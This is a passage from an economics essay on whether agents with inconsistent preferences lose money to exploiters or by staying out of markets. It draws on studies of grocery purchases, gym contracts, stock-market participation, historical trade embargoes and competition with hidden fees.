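Some of the violations may come from errors in the price data. About 14 per cent of purchases were not made at the shelf price, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues could see a coupon only when a household used it, so they worked with shelf prices and treated the discounts as measurement error. They then asked how large an index such errors could produce for a perfectly consistent household. If the errors varied as much as the coupon discounts did, every violation was small enough to be the result of such errors. The researchers had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before about 5 per cent of the violations became too large to explain by error.

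The test tends, by design, to excuse too many violations, so passing it is weak evidence that the households were consistent. But passing does mean that very little of the 6 per cent could be real inconsistency.

Tastes might also have changed during the two years. To check, Echenique and colleagues compared spending on ice cream with spending on all other food. If people's tastes shifted with the seasons, pairs of purchases from summer and winter should have had a higher index than pairs from winter and spring. Instead it was lower, averaging 1.52 per cent for summer and winter and 2.16 per cent for winter and spring. The test isn't quite conclusive, because shops tend to cut prices when demand peaks, which can hide a change in taste. Someone whose tastes change can still lose money to a trader if, like the worker who swaps her shifts, she doesn't see the change coming.

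When simulated shoppers divided the same budgets among the goods at random, on average only three or four of the 494 broke the axiom. Real households broke it about a hundred times as often, though they probably don't shop less sensibly than they would by choosing at random. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choices can look very close to rational ones. The number of households that break the axiom is therefore a poor guide to how careless people are.

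It is also unclear whether the index reflects how consistently a person chooses outside the supermarket. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports no correlation between people's consistency in supermarket purchases and their consistency in experiments, either on the money pump index or on other measures. Consistency in one experiment is moderately correlated with consistency in another. A trader with someone's grocery receipts would probably learn little about whether that person would accept the dean's offers.

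### Paying for a gym and staying at home

Some real businesses profit from their customers' mistakes. For example, institutions make money from trades with individual investors, and gyms make money from members who don't come.

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for about three years. Staff swiped a card at each visit, so the researchers could compare what members paid with how often they went. At the two larger clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month on a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Non-members could buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

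The researchers focused on 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month on average, with little or no help from an employer. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times, so each visit cost them $17.27, compared with $10 with a pass. Four in five would have saved money by using passes for the same number of visits. Those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow them for longer spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than passes would have cost. That extra $614 is about eight times what the arbitrageur could make from the household with three violations.

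Much of the loss seems to come from the automatic renewal. People on annual contracts also overpaid in their first year, at about $15 a visit, but over their whole membership they lost nothing on average. They had to decide whether to sign up again when their contract ran out, and the average member in a second year went 27 per cent more often. Monthly members typically waited more than two full months after their last visit to cancel, and paid about $185 for that time at $80 a month.

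There are several possible reasons for choosing the monthly contract:

- Some people dislike paying at the door and will accept a higher average price to avoid it.
- A self-aware member might choose a flat fee on purpose, because once they have paid it each visit is free and they are more likely to go. But this doesn't explain why they would take so long to cancel after they stop going.
- Forgetfulness explains the late cancellations but not the original choice.
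- Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation. In a small survey at a shopping mall, gym-goers expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, whereas members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. These were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who expected to go 9.5 times would have been right to pay $80 a month, or $8.42 a visit.

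Overconfidence isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistent preferences. One member may be naive about how their preferences will change, while another may have stable preferences but underestimate how busy they will be. Both would choose the monthly contract and put off cancelling it, and DellaVigna and Malmendier's findings fit either explanation. The $614 therefore includes some losses unrelated to inconsistent preferences.

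The clubs also don't need to know anything about a particular member, because they offer everyone the same contracts. A member can avoid the loss and still use the gym by buying the ten-visit pass, which the same clubs sell.

### Losing money when nobody is after it

Inconsistency can cost an agent money even if no arbitrageur exploits it, as with the shopper who wastes $2 in the coffee and tea example. Whether cyclic preferences cause this kind of loss depends on what the agent is choosing.

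In the preliminary draft *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, Turocy (2005) considers an agent who is repeatedly offered two goods picked at random from a larger set and consumes one of them. For example, an office kitchen might put out two of three drinks each day, with every pair equally likely. A worker who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will drink each of them on a third of the days. She pays no fees and loses nothing, but she doesn't gain anything either, since she could get the same mix by choosing one of three consistent rankings at random each morning. Turocy proves that cyclic choices never achieve a long-run mix that consistent choices couldn't. He also thinks the conditions for exploitation are unlikely to arise by chance.

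That is true of the drinks, but the result changes if the agent keeps what it chooses and pays to switch. Suppose the candidate holds one of the three contracts and is occasionally offered one of the other two at random, with a $20 fee for switching. They judge each offer as if it were the last. They always prefer exactly one of the other two contracts to the one they hold, so they accept half the offers on average. Each switch takes them one step around the same cycle, so after six offers, on average, they hold their original contract again and have paid $60. A candidate with consistent preferences would switch at most twice.

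Random offers therefore cost the candidate an average of $10 each, half of what the dean would collect. The money might go to a recruiter or a removal firm that doesn't know the candidate's preferences are cyclic. With one offer a year, the candidate would lose about $10 a year, which is little reason to stop looking for a better job.

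## What does staying out of the market cost?

Losing $10 a year to random offers is a good reason to leave the job market only if the candidate would gain little by staying, so they need to know what they would miss. If their preferences were consistent, the loss from a missed trade would in principle be the difference in value between what they would have received and what they have. With cyclic preferences, it isn't obvious that they miss anything. Suppose they keep contract A and never hear about contract C. This seems like a missed gain, since they prefer C to A, but accepting C would also have left them two improvements short of A, since they prefer B to C and A to B.

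### Which missed trades are losses?

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but this gives contradictory answers when the choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but count x as better than y for a person only if, roughly, that person never chooses y when x is available.

Applying this to the candidate also requires knowing which contract they would choose if the dean offered all three at once. Suppose they would choose A.

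| Contracts compared | Choice when only these two are on offer | Choice when all three are on offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A is better |
| B and C | B | A | B is better |
| A and C | C | A | Unclear |

The candidate never picks C when B is available, so B is better than C, even though they take A from the full set. But they choose C over A in one situation and A over C in another, so neither A nor C is better than the other. By this standard, a candidate who stays at home with contract A loses nothing by not hearing about C. But missing the post at another university, worth $500 more to them than any of the dean's three contracts, is a loss if they would choose it from any set of offers that included it.

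The standard itself can't be cyclic. Suppose it ranked contract A above B, B above C, and C above A. Then a candidate offered all three could never choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by another. But the candidate has to choose one, and that choice breaks the cycle. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that nobody can money-pump a planner who uses their standard, however erratic the choices it is based on. Their conclusion requires evidence about the three-way choice. With only the pairwise choices, the standard reproduces the candidate's cycle.

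The same approach can put a monetary value on a missed trade, though often only as a range. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $6 for a jar of honey after seeing an irrelevant low number, and up to $10 after seeing a high one. A stall sells the honey for $5, but she stays away from the market. More than $5 in compensation would certainly make up for the missed jar, and less than $1 certainly wouldn't. Between those amounts, her choices conflict. If the honey cost $8, it would be unclear whether she lost anything by staying away. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such ranges shrink towards the usual single figure as the inconsistencies get smaller, so ordinary estimates of the gains from trade are about right for people who are only slightly inconsistent.

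For people whose preferences change over time, the standard can be too cautious to be useful. The worker with two shifts prefers the early one on Monday and the late one on Friday. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell from choices alone which day's view to trust, so it isn't clear that she loses anything by missing Monday's swap. Longer delays make the problem worse. Suppose someone values every future benefit at 95 per cent of the same benefit today, however long the wait, and can reconsider every day. If satisfaction is proportional to money, then by Bernheim and Rangel's formula a benefit thirty days away is clearly better than $1 today only if it is worth more than $4.66. Below about $1.05, the dollar is clearly better. Between those amounts, neither is clearly better, because the person would choose the later benefit in a single binding decision today, but some series of daily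 decisions would lead them to take the dollar instead. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with numbers like these, their standard may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

Oddly, the standard makes it unclear whether the candidate in the Upfront Money Pump loses by paying the dean. The candidate pays $20 to keep A, but could have kept it for free by refusing three times. Bernheim and Rangel treat the order in which options arrive as a circumstance of the choice, like the time of day, so the candidate has chosen A with a $20 charge when A without one was available. To call the payment a loss, one has to disregard choices made in stages and rely on what the candidate would choose if offered A with and without the charge at the same time.

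Bernheim and Rangel consider setting aside staged choices when they discuss saving, and they would also set aside choices by people who misunderstood their options. But they don't think the person's own choices can settle which ones to set aside. Asking the person which of two decisions to respect only produces a third decision, which may conflict with the others. The judgement has to be based on something else, such as evidence that the person misread the offer. Bernheim has argued that abandoning choice as the standard and measuring well-being directly has serious conceptual difficulties of its own.

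### A break-even rule

Suppose the candidate can separate the two kinds of encounter. Ordinary ones bring gains that their choices never contradict, and exploitative ones take money and give nothing back. The rule below is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. If a share *q* of encounters is exploitative and each of those costs *L*, while each of the rest brings a gain *G*, then staying in the market pays when

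(1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently q < G / (G + L)

If *G* is $10 and *L* is $60 (the cost of one lap with the dean), the threshold is 10/70, or one encounter in seven. At that rate, one bad encounter cancels the $60 gained from six good ones. The candidate should stay in the market if fewer than one in seven encounters are with exploiters, and leave if more are.

The threshold depends heavily on how long a bad encounter lasts.

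| What happens when the candidate meets an exploiter | Average loss | Staying pays if exploiters are rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, they see through the offer and refuse; otherwise they go round once | $30 | 1 in 4 |
| They go round once and quit | $60 | 1 in 7 |
| After each lap, they have an even chance of quitting | $120 | 1 in 13 |
| After each lap, they have a one-in-ten chance of quitting | $600 | 1 in 61 |
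| They go round eighty-three times | $4,980 | 1 in 499 |

A candidate who reliably quits after one lap can tolerate about seventy times as many exploiters as one who goes on until the salary is gone. Even a very safe market may not be worth entering for someone who can't stop. People who can stop get much of the protection of withdrawal from a simple limit on total losses, and they can still make the good trades.

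Good encounters can repeat too, so it would be misleading to add up the losses from a bad relationship over many years but count the gains from a good one only once. If an honest employer is worth $10 a year to the candidate for twenty years, *G* is $200, and staying in the market pays even if three in four employers are exploitative, as long as each of those takes only $60.

A suspicious candidate can also lose the gains from trading with honest people. In the first row of the table, the candidate turns away half the exploiters and no one else. If the candidate also turned away half the honest traders, their gains would halve along with their losses, and the threshold would go back to one in seven. Refusing people therefore helps only if the candidate is better than chance at telling exploiters from honest traders.

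The rule is harder to apply to an inconsistent agent, whose gain from an ordinary trade may be a range, like the value of the honey. If *G* is between $5 and $15, the threshold is between one in thirteen and one in five, and if the proportion of exploiters falls within that range, the agent's choices don't determine whether it should stay. The rule also weights gains and losses by their probabilities and adds them up. An agent that violates independence may not rank its prospects this way, so it might reject the rule for a single encounter even though the weighted sum is what it would get on average over many.

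In everyday shopping the rule usually favours staying in the market. Hájek's remark that most people have no scheming bookmakers nearby means that *q* is small. The losses can be small too. The grocery household with three violations could have lost about 1.4 per cent of its food spending to a perfectly informed arbitrageur. Giving up the shops would make sense only if the food was worth less than 1.4 per cent more to the household than it cost, and few households value food so little.

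### Households that stay out of the stock market

People can't easily stop buying food, but many never buy shares. The Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market* cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 62 per cent of Americans owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. SUERF's *Why Do Euro Area Consumers Not Invest in Stocks* reports that fewer than 40 per cent of the Europeans surveyed did. These figures don't measure what staying out costs. Some people stay out because they have no savings to invest, and others because they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

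Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, estimated the cost using detailed records of Swedish households' investments. They looked at two mistakes. A household is "down" if it holds a poorly diversified portfolio, taking risks that a wider spread of investments would remove. It is "out" if it holds no risky investments at all.

The cost of staying out of the market depends on the return the household would have earned by investing. People who stay out would probably not have invested well. When Calvet and colleagues allowed for this instead of assuming a good portfolio, their estimate of the cost fell by almost half.

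This supports withdrawal up to a point, since an agent that would trade badly gives up less by not trading, but more than half of the cost remains. In an invented example, suppose that a household has $10,000 in cash, that a good portfolio would earn 4 per cent a year more than cash on average, and that the household's own portfolio would earn only 2 per cent more. Staying out costs the household about $200 in the first year, compared with $400 for a good investor. Over thirty years, with returns reinvested, it costs about $8,100 compared with $22,400. Being a poor investor reduces the long-run cost by nearly two-thirds, but the household would still end up with 80 per cent more money by investing badly than by staying in cash.

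Some of the forgone return is payment for bearing risk, which a household that hates risk might reasonably turn down. The figures in the example therefore overstate how much worse off the household is.

Among the Swedes who did invest, few did very badly. Calvet and colleagues found that the median household's average return was close to the highest available for the amount of risk it took. Many households held mostly mutual funds and cash, with few individual shares, so an ordinary saver could do well with a fund. Financially sophisticated households invested more efficiently but took more risk, and overall they lost more from poor diversification.

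These households may all have had consistent preferences. Someone can hold too few shares, or none, because they expect prices to fall or don't know about diversification. The Swedish data show how much a market can be worth to people who make mistakes in it. That is relevant to an inconsistent agent, but the data don't measure how much such an agent would lose to exploiters.

### Two countries that cut themselves off

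Few individuals have given up trade altogether, and those who have don't usually keep accounts. Countries have sometimes done both. In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. Britain and France were at war, and the British navy was stopping American merchant ships, seizing cargoes and forcing sailors into its service. Jefferson wanted to put pressure on Britain, but he also wanted to keep American ships and sailors out of reach. In that respect, the embargo was a withdrawal from trade to avoid being preyed upon.

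In *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (autarky is economic self-sufficiency), Irwin (2005) estimated the cost of the American trade embargo. Merchandise exports fell by more than 80 per cent and imports by nearly half. Because Americans could export so little of their cotton, flour, tobacco and rice, the prices of these goods fell by 27 per cent at home, while the prices of imported goods rose by about a third. To estimate the cost, Irwin revalued the trade of 1807 at the embargo's prices, assuming that shipping prices fell as much as export prices.

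| | Value in 1807 | Price change | Value at embargo prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports and shipping services sold | $90.8 million | −27% | $66.3 million |
| Imports kept for use at home | $85.1 million | +33% | $113.2 million |

At embargo prices, the goods Americans used to import were worth $46.9 million more than what they had given in exchange. To estimate the loss, Irwin subtracts $7.7 million for tariffs collected on the imports that still arrived and $1.5 million for a net transfer from abroad. He also subtracts $2.3 million because people made some of the goods they had previously imported, and another $2.3 million because they switched to consuming other things, though he had little evidence on the size of either adjustment. This leaves a cost of $33.1 million, or about 5 per cent of the country's output in 1807. Other assumptions about how well people adapted give between 4.2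 and 5.5 per cent. An earlier draft by Irwin (2001) put the cost at 8 per cent, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

The sum leaves out the ships and cargoes that the embargo saved from capture, so it measures the cost of the protection but not its benefit. Congress decided that the cost was too high. The House had passed the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. By then merchants were increasingly ignoring the embargo, and Britain hadn't changed its policy.

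Japan provides evidence from the opposite direction. Its rulers cut off almost all foreign trade from 1635 until Western powers forced them to reopen it in 1859. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with open trade. Bernhofen and Brown took Japan's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled the amounts down to allow for growth since the 1850s, and valued them at prices from before the opening. By this measure, the imports were worth about 0.22 gold ryō a person more than the exports, when annual income was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō a person. They conclude that the gain was at most 8 or 9 per cent of national income. In a later summary, they put it at about 7 per cent.

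The estimated gain is an upper limit because Japan had to move workers and land into silk and tea to pay for its imports, which may have pushed up the cost of producing silk and tea. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan imported about 230 pieces of woollen cloth a year around 1830, and more than 15,000 pieces of woollens of all kinds in the first half-year of open trade.

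Both estimates concern countries, and neither is evidence about agents with inconsistent preferences. Bernhofen and Brown's measure assumes that the country's choices are consistent enough to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out two-step cycles like the coffee and tea shopper's. For an agent that breaks this axiom, the calculation no longer has its usual meaning, and one needs a standard like Bernheim and Rangel's instead.

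These figures probably also understate what total withdrawal would cost a person. Foreign trade was about 13 per cent of American output in 1807, whereas most people today buy nearly everything they consume. When Japan closed its borders, its large population could still trade internally, and it had merchants, regional specialities and busy commodity markets. A person who stopped trading would have nobody to specialise with, and would probably lose much more than 5 or 9 per cent of their income if they had to grow their own food and make their own shoes.

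### Costs that grow with time

The embargo lasted fourteen months and Japan's seclusion more than two centuries, yet the two estimates are similar. One reason is that people adapt. Irwin thought American manufacturers would have replaced more imports if the embargo had continued, and workshops in Philadelphia were already making more carpets, glass and soap. Japan began producing its own raw silk and sugar. An agent that stops trading would likewise get better at doing without, so it should lose less over time from missing any particular good.

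Other costs increase, and the Japanese estimate deliberately leaves out what may be the largest, the loss of foreign technology. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Japan began importing Western technology on any scale, to isolate the effect of trade in ordinary goods. They cite an estimate that income per head in one advanced region grew by 0.4 per cent a year in the century before the 1840s, and give a figure of 1.5 per cent for Japan in the late nineteenth century, after large investments in capital and foreign technology. Over thirty years, the faster rate leaves people almost 40 per cent richer than the slower one. Trade doesn't account for the whole difference, but even a quarter of it would exceed the estimated 8 or 9 per cent.

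Isolation also deprives an agent of information about prices. Around 1830, Japan had withdrawn from nearly all foreign trade, and the Dutch were among the very few foreigners allowed to sell there. For woollen and worsted cloth, they charged between two and a half and almost five times the price of similar cloth in Canton. The shogun's treasury then roughly doubled the price before selling the cloth to Japanese merchants. An agent that withdraws from most markets but still needs a few things can be overcharged in the same way, since it has few sellers to choose from and doesn't see what other buyers pay.

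An agent that stays out of the market also gets no practice. Someone who first buys shares at sixty has to choose among funds and fees that others have compared for decades, with less time to recover from a bad choice. Practice may or may not make an agent's preferences more consistent, but the agent at least learns how contracts work and which charges to look for. The longer it stays out, the worse it is likely to do when it re-enters, which makes staying out look wiser than it was at the start.

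Finally, an agent that doesn't trade has to rely on what it already owns. American planters under the embargo had plenty of cotton, but it was worth much less to them because they couldn't exchange it for foreign goods. The candidate who takes contract A and never negotiates again is safe from the dean but tied to one department, one town and one salary. This may not matter in the first year, but after ten years the department may have shrunk, or the candidate's family may have outgrown the house.

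Changes like these alter *G*, and the share of exploiters can also change, so an agent should recalculate the break-even rule from time to time. But an agent that has withdrawn completely has no new encounters to base the calculation on, so a candidate who gave up negotiating because of one dean might never learn that the dean had retired.

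## Is it enough to avoid the sophisticated counterparties?

A candidate who refuses to deal with the dean but keeps talking to other universities gives up very little, and will probably hear when the dean retires. But they have to know whom to refuse. If they can't tell, they might still be safe in a market where rivals undercut anyone who overcharges.

### Recognising an exploiter

The dean is easy to avoid because he makes every offer in person. On a stock exchange, buyers can't see who is selling. People who take out a mortgage or buy a fund often deal with a broker, who may be honest but know little about the firm that designed the product.

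Sellers may spot vulnerable buyers more easily than buyers spot exploitative sellers. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) cites a study by Ru and Schoar of credit card offers mailed to Americans. Card issuers sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates and much higher fees for paying late or going over the limit. The issuers knew a good deal about the recipients, who had only the letter to judge the issuers by.

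An agent that knows nothing about the seller can still ask why anybody would make the offer. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $80, $100 or $120, with equal probability, and an anonymous seller wants $100 for it, which is its average value. A seller who knew the true value would keep the share if it was worth $120, so the buyer would get one worth $80 or $100. If the buyer then offered $90, the average of those two, the seller would keep the $100 share too, and the buyer would always get the $80 one. Economists call this adverse selection. The shares on offer are worse than average because the sellers choose which ones to sell.

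Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered rational traders who start with the same beliefs and have already made every exchange that benefits both sides. They proved that if one trader then learns something in private, this can't lead to a new trade, because the others would ask why that trader was suddenly willing. Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade*, write that informed traders trade only with people who have some other reason to trade. These people may value money differently, for instance because they need cash, or they may fail to draw the right conclusion from the offer.

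Some sellers do need cash. If half of all sellers would sell whatever the share was worth, and the other half know its value, the buyer breaks even at $95. The buyer can therefore avoid a loss by taking $5 off the price, without working out which kind of seller they have met. An agent that pays the full $100 also gets the informed sellers' $100 shares, but still loses $4 a share on average.

Asking why the other side is trading is also a better test than asking how clever they are. Even a clever grocer sells milk because his customers value it more than he does. Barlevy (2015) uses the term speculative trading for the opposite case, where people trade because they expect to profit at someone else's expense. The dean fails this test, since all he gets from the candidate's change of rank is the fee. The test is less useful for something like a bank account, which benefits customers but may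 come with charges they haven't noticed.

### Does competition make avoidance unnecessary?

Laibson imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they think eating it will save their life. In a competitive market this mistake costs them nothing, because they pay the same for apples as everyone else. But if they think only apples from Laibson's farm will work, and he knows it, he can charge them almost $10 million.

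Competition can also protect people whose preferences change over time. Laibson's example is a consumer called Naif, who has three days to plan for. In hundreds of dollars, she has 3 to spend on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Her satisfaction, as she judges it on each of the first two days, is

Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she spends on each day. She always gives the present day twice the weight of any later one. On day 1 she therefore cares equally about days 2 and 3 and would like to divide her money evenly between them. On day 2 she will want to spend more straight away, but she doesn't expect this.

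| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |
| One trader, after the first trade | $291 | $146 | $146 | $583 |
| One trader, after the second trade | $291 | $184 | $92 | $567 |
| Competing traders, after the first trade | $300 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |

If she can deal with only one trader, he charges her $17 for the even split and then $16 to undo it. Each trade leaves her at least as satisfied by that day's standards, but she ends up with less to spend on all three days. When traders compete, she can move money between days dollar for dollar. She still makes two pointless trades, but loses no money. A self-aware agent would keep her $600 even with only one trader, because she would foresee the second trade.

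Yariv and Laibson prove a general version of this result for competitive equilibria, in which supply equals demand and everyone does what seems best to them at the current prices. No consumer in such an equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, however wrong her beliefs about her own future behaviour are.

The result changes if trading is costly. If Naif pays a $2 fee for each of her two trades in the competitive market, she ends up with her original plan and $4 less. A self-aware agent wouldn't make either trade. Yariv and Laibson find that when there are transaction costs, losses of this kind are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Naif loses the $4 even if nobody exploits her, so avoiding sophisticated traders wouldn't prevent the loss.

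### What the theorem leaves out

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind the theorem. Consumers know current and future prices, and those prices don't change. Preferences are also time-separable, meaning the satisfaction from one day's consumption doesn't depend on what the person consumed on other days. This rules out habits and addictions, which are some of the most familiar ways people lose money by changing their minds.

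Yariv and Laibson give an example of what can go wrong without separability. On day 1, a consumer cares only about how much she will consume on day 3. On day 2, her satisfaction is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are her consumption on each day in thousands of dollars and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is ½ and prices are the same on all three days. If she starts day 2 with $800, she will spend $600 and leave only $200 for day 3. If she starts with $500, she will save all of it. So if she has $800 on day 1, she does best to throw away $300. Spending it on day 1 wouldn't work, because she would then see less need to save on day 2. She loses more than a third of her money even though she predicts her own behaviour correctly and nobody is trying to exploit her.

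Selden and Wei prove that the protection extends to some non-separable preferences. Under these preferences, naive and self-aware agents consume the same amounts, and a single stable set of preferences could explain their behaviour. But Gabrieli and Ghosal show that a competitive equilibrium may not exist when preferences change over time, and without one the theorem offers no protection.

The theorem also covers only one kind of inconsistency. Naif's preferences change from day to day, but on any given day they are complete and free of cycles. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the candidate, whose preferences are always cyclic, or agents with incomplete preferences. Selden and Wei's version involves no uncertainty, so it doesn't cover the traveller choosing between Paris and Rome either.

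Competition would still help the candidate. If several deans offered the same swaps, they would undercut one another until the fee covered only the paperwork. If the paperwork cost $2, a lap would cost $6 instead of $60, and eighty-three laps would cost $498. But the candidate would have no more reason to stop than before.

Finally, a consumer can keep all her money and still end up worse off. Laibson gives the example of a self-aware agent who has the same preferences as Naif but starts with $250, $200 and $150 for days 1, 2 and 3. In a competitive market, she ends up spending $300, $200 and $100. The total is still $600, but she is worse off by her preferences on each day. On day 1, she would rather have kept the original plan. On day 2, she has the same amount to spend but less left for day 3, and on day 3 she has less to spend.

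She trades anyway because she knows that if she left $350 for the last two days, she would spend about $233 of it on day 2 and only $117 on day 3. Since she can't protect the money for day 3, she would rather spend $50 of it on day 1. Refusing to trade on day 1 wouldn't help her unless she could also stop herself from trading on day 2. Without a market, she would have kept the plan that all three of her selves prefer.

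### Cheap accounts and expensive extras

Consumers often don't know all the prices they will pay. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, study products with extra charges that some buyers don't think about until later. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide. Half the customers are naive and run up $90 a year in fees, while the other half avoid the fees by taking trouble that they value at $10. Competition drives the bank's profit down to zero, so the price of the account is

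$100 − ½ × $90 = $55

| | Naive customer | Careful customer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the account | $55 | $55 |
| Fees, or trouble taken to avoid them | $90 | $10 |
| Total at this bank | $145 | $65 |
| Total at a rival with one flat price | $100 | $100 |

The bank makes no money from its customers' mistakes. The extra $45 that each naive customer pays goes to a careful one as a discount. If a rival that charged a flat $100 tried to win over the naive customers by telling them about the fees, they could stay with their bank, avoid the fees and pay $65. Laibson calls this the curse of education. Competing banks have no reason to warn customers, so the fees can persist even though any bank could expose them.

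An agent that doesn't trust itself has a reason to choose the flat price even when it knows about the fees. Suppose it takes the trouble to avoid them every year but sometimes slips and pays the full $90. The flat price is cheaper if it slips in more than about 39 per cent of years. The agent can make this choice without deciding whether the first bank is wicked, but it needs a realistic idea of its own behaviour, which a naive agent is unlikely to have.

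Laibson's evidence suggests that many buyers overlook such charges. In a survey he cites, only 3 per cent of printer buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought. For a $29.99 printer, he found that printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost $2,400. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay with different postage charges. The average buyer paid $7.54 when postage was free and $10.14 in total when postage was $3.99. If bidders had taken full account of the postage, the two totals would have been the same, so they seem to have ignored about two-thirds of it.

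More sellers may not help much either. Laibson describes a model in which firms sell identical goods but buyers misjudge how much each one is worth to them. Each buyer picks the product they overrate the most, so sellers can charge above cost. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from ten sellers to a million reduces the mark-up by only about two-thirds. If the errors are evenly spread within fixed limits, competition practically eliminates the mark-up.

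A lender can write a loan contract that costs the borrower more if her preferences change. In *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) study competing lenders who offer cheap terms to borrowers who repay quickly and impose large penalties for delaying even a small part of the repayment. For example, a loan might be free for a month and cost $200 after that. A naive borrower takes it because she expects to repay within the month. When the month is up, she would rather keep the money and repay later, so she pays the $200.

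The lenders make no profit in this model, because competition forces them to pass on the expected penalties as better terms at the start. The borrower is still harmed, because she borrows too much and repays too late. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that even a slightly naive borrower can be much worse off, because lenders can design the loan so that she only just expects to repay on time and then only just decides not to. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue for banning large penalties for small delays. The borrower could protect herself by avoiding this type of loan, but looking for an honest lender wouldn't help if competition has led all lenders to offer the same terms.

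### When a low price is a bad sign

A wary buyer might avoid anything that looks too cheap. Antler and Spiegler's *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (2025) examines a market where a low price usually means high hidden charges. Some firms are better at extracting these charges or have fewer scruples about doing so, and buyers can't tell which kind of firm they are dealing with. When the price is low, only the most exploitative firms can cover their costs, so only they stay in the market.

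In an example that fits the model, a product is worth $60 to every buyer and costs $50 to supply. Mild and harsh months are equally common. A firm can extract at most $24 in hidden charges in a mild month and $40 in a harsh one, and the amounts firms extract are spread evenly from zero to that month's maximum. Discerning buyers can tell from the price which kind of month it is. Undiscerning buyers know only the average hidden charge.

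| Buyers in the market | Mild month: price + average hidden charge | Harsh month: price + average hidden charge |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning only | $46 + $14 = $60 | $30 + $30 = $60 |
| Undiscerning only | $38 + $18 = $56 | $38 + $26 = $64 |
| Both | $46 + $14 = $60 | $40.67 + $24.67 = $65.33 |

When all the buyers are discerning, the price falls by $16 in harsh months, exactly as much as the hidden charge rises, so a low price accurately indicates a high hidden charge. When all the buyers are undiscerning, they pay the same price every month, gaining $4 on each purchase in mild months and losing $4 in harsh ones.

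Undiscerning buyers do worse when discerning buyers join them. The discerning buyers know when the hidden charge is low, so they outbid the undiscerning buyers in mild months and stay away in harsh ones. The undiscerning buyers therefore buy only in harsh months, and lose $5.33 each time. They would find this kind of loss hard to notice because, unlike the naive bank customers, they take the hidden charge into account and estimate it correctly on average.

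Knowing a little can also be worse than knowing nothing. Antler and Spiegler describe a market with two separate warning signs. Buyers who can read only one of them buy when it looks favourable, not realising that the other must then be bad, and they overpay. Buyers who can't read either sign never think the product is worth the price, so they don't buy it and lose nothing, which Antler and Spiegler call a "loser's blessing". A buyer who can read only one sign would do better to stay out of such a market than to try to choose carefully within it.

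### Losing to nobody in particular

An agent can lose its money in a market even if no individual trader sets out to take it. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who look at one person who has already bought a lottery, and buy it themselves if that person did well. Suppose a buyer gains $1 nine times out of ten and loses $20 the rest of the time. Buyers lose $1.10 on average, but nine people in ten will look at someone who won and therefore buy.

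Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit people who copy others' profitable purchases, through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Because the asset never pays anything, one trader's profit must come at another's expense. If someone buys at $5 and sells at $8, a second person may take this as proof that buying is a good idea, copy them, and be left holding the asset. The first person sold at the market price and may never have heard of the second.

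Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026) gives a similar example. An investor called Mr X expects recent price movements to continue, and two traders, Ping and Pong, gradually end up with all his money. Every trade he makes is sensible given his model of the market, and the traders might honestly say they didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

Yariv and Laibson's theorem doesn't rule out either case because it assumes that people know future prices. Consumers can keep their money even if they are completely wrong about themselves, but they don't have the same protection if they are wrong about prices.

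*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) shows how large trading losses can be in a real market, using a complete record of investors' trades in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. On most exchanges, researchers can't see who made each trade. The Taiwanese records included this information, so Barber and colleagues could treat all individual investors as one portfolio and all institutions as another. Gains and losses between individuals cancel out within the first portfolio, so any loss that remains must have gone to institutions or to trading costs.

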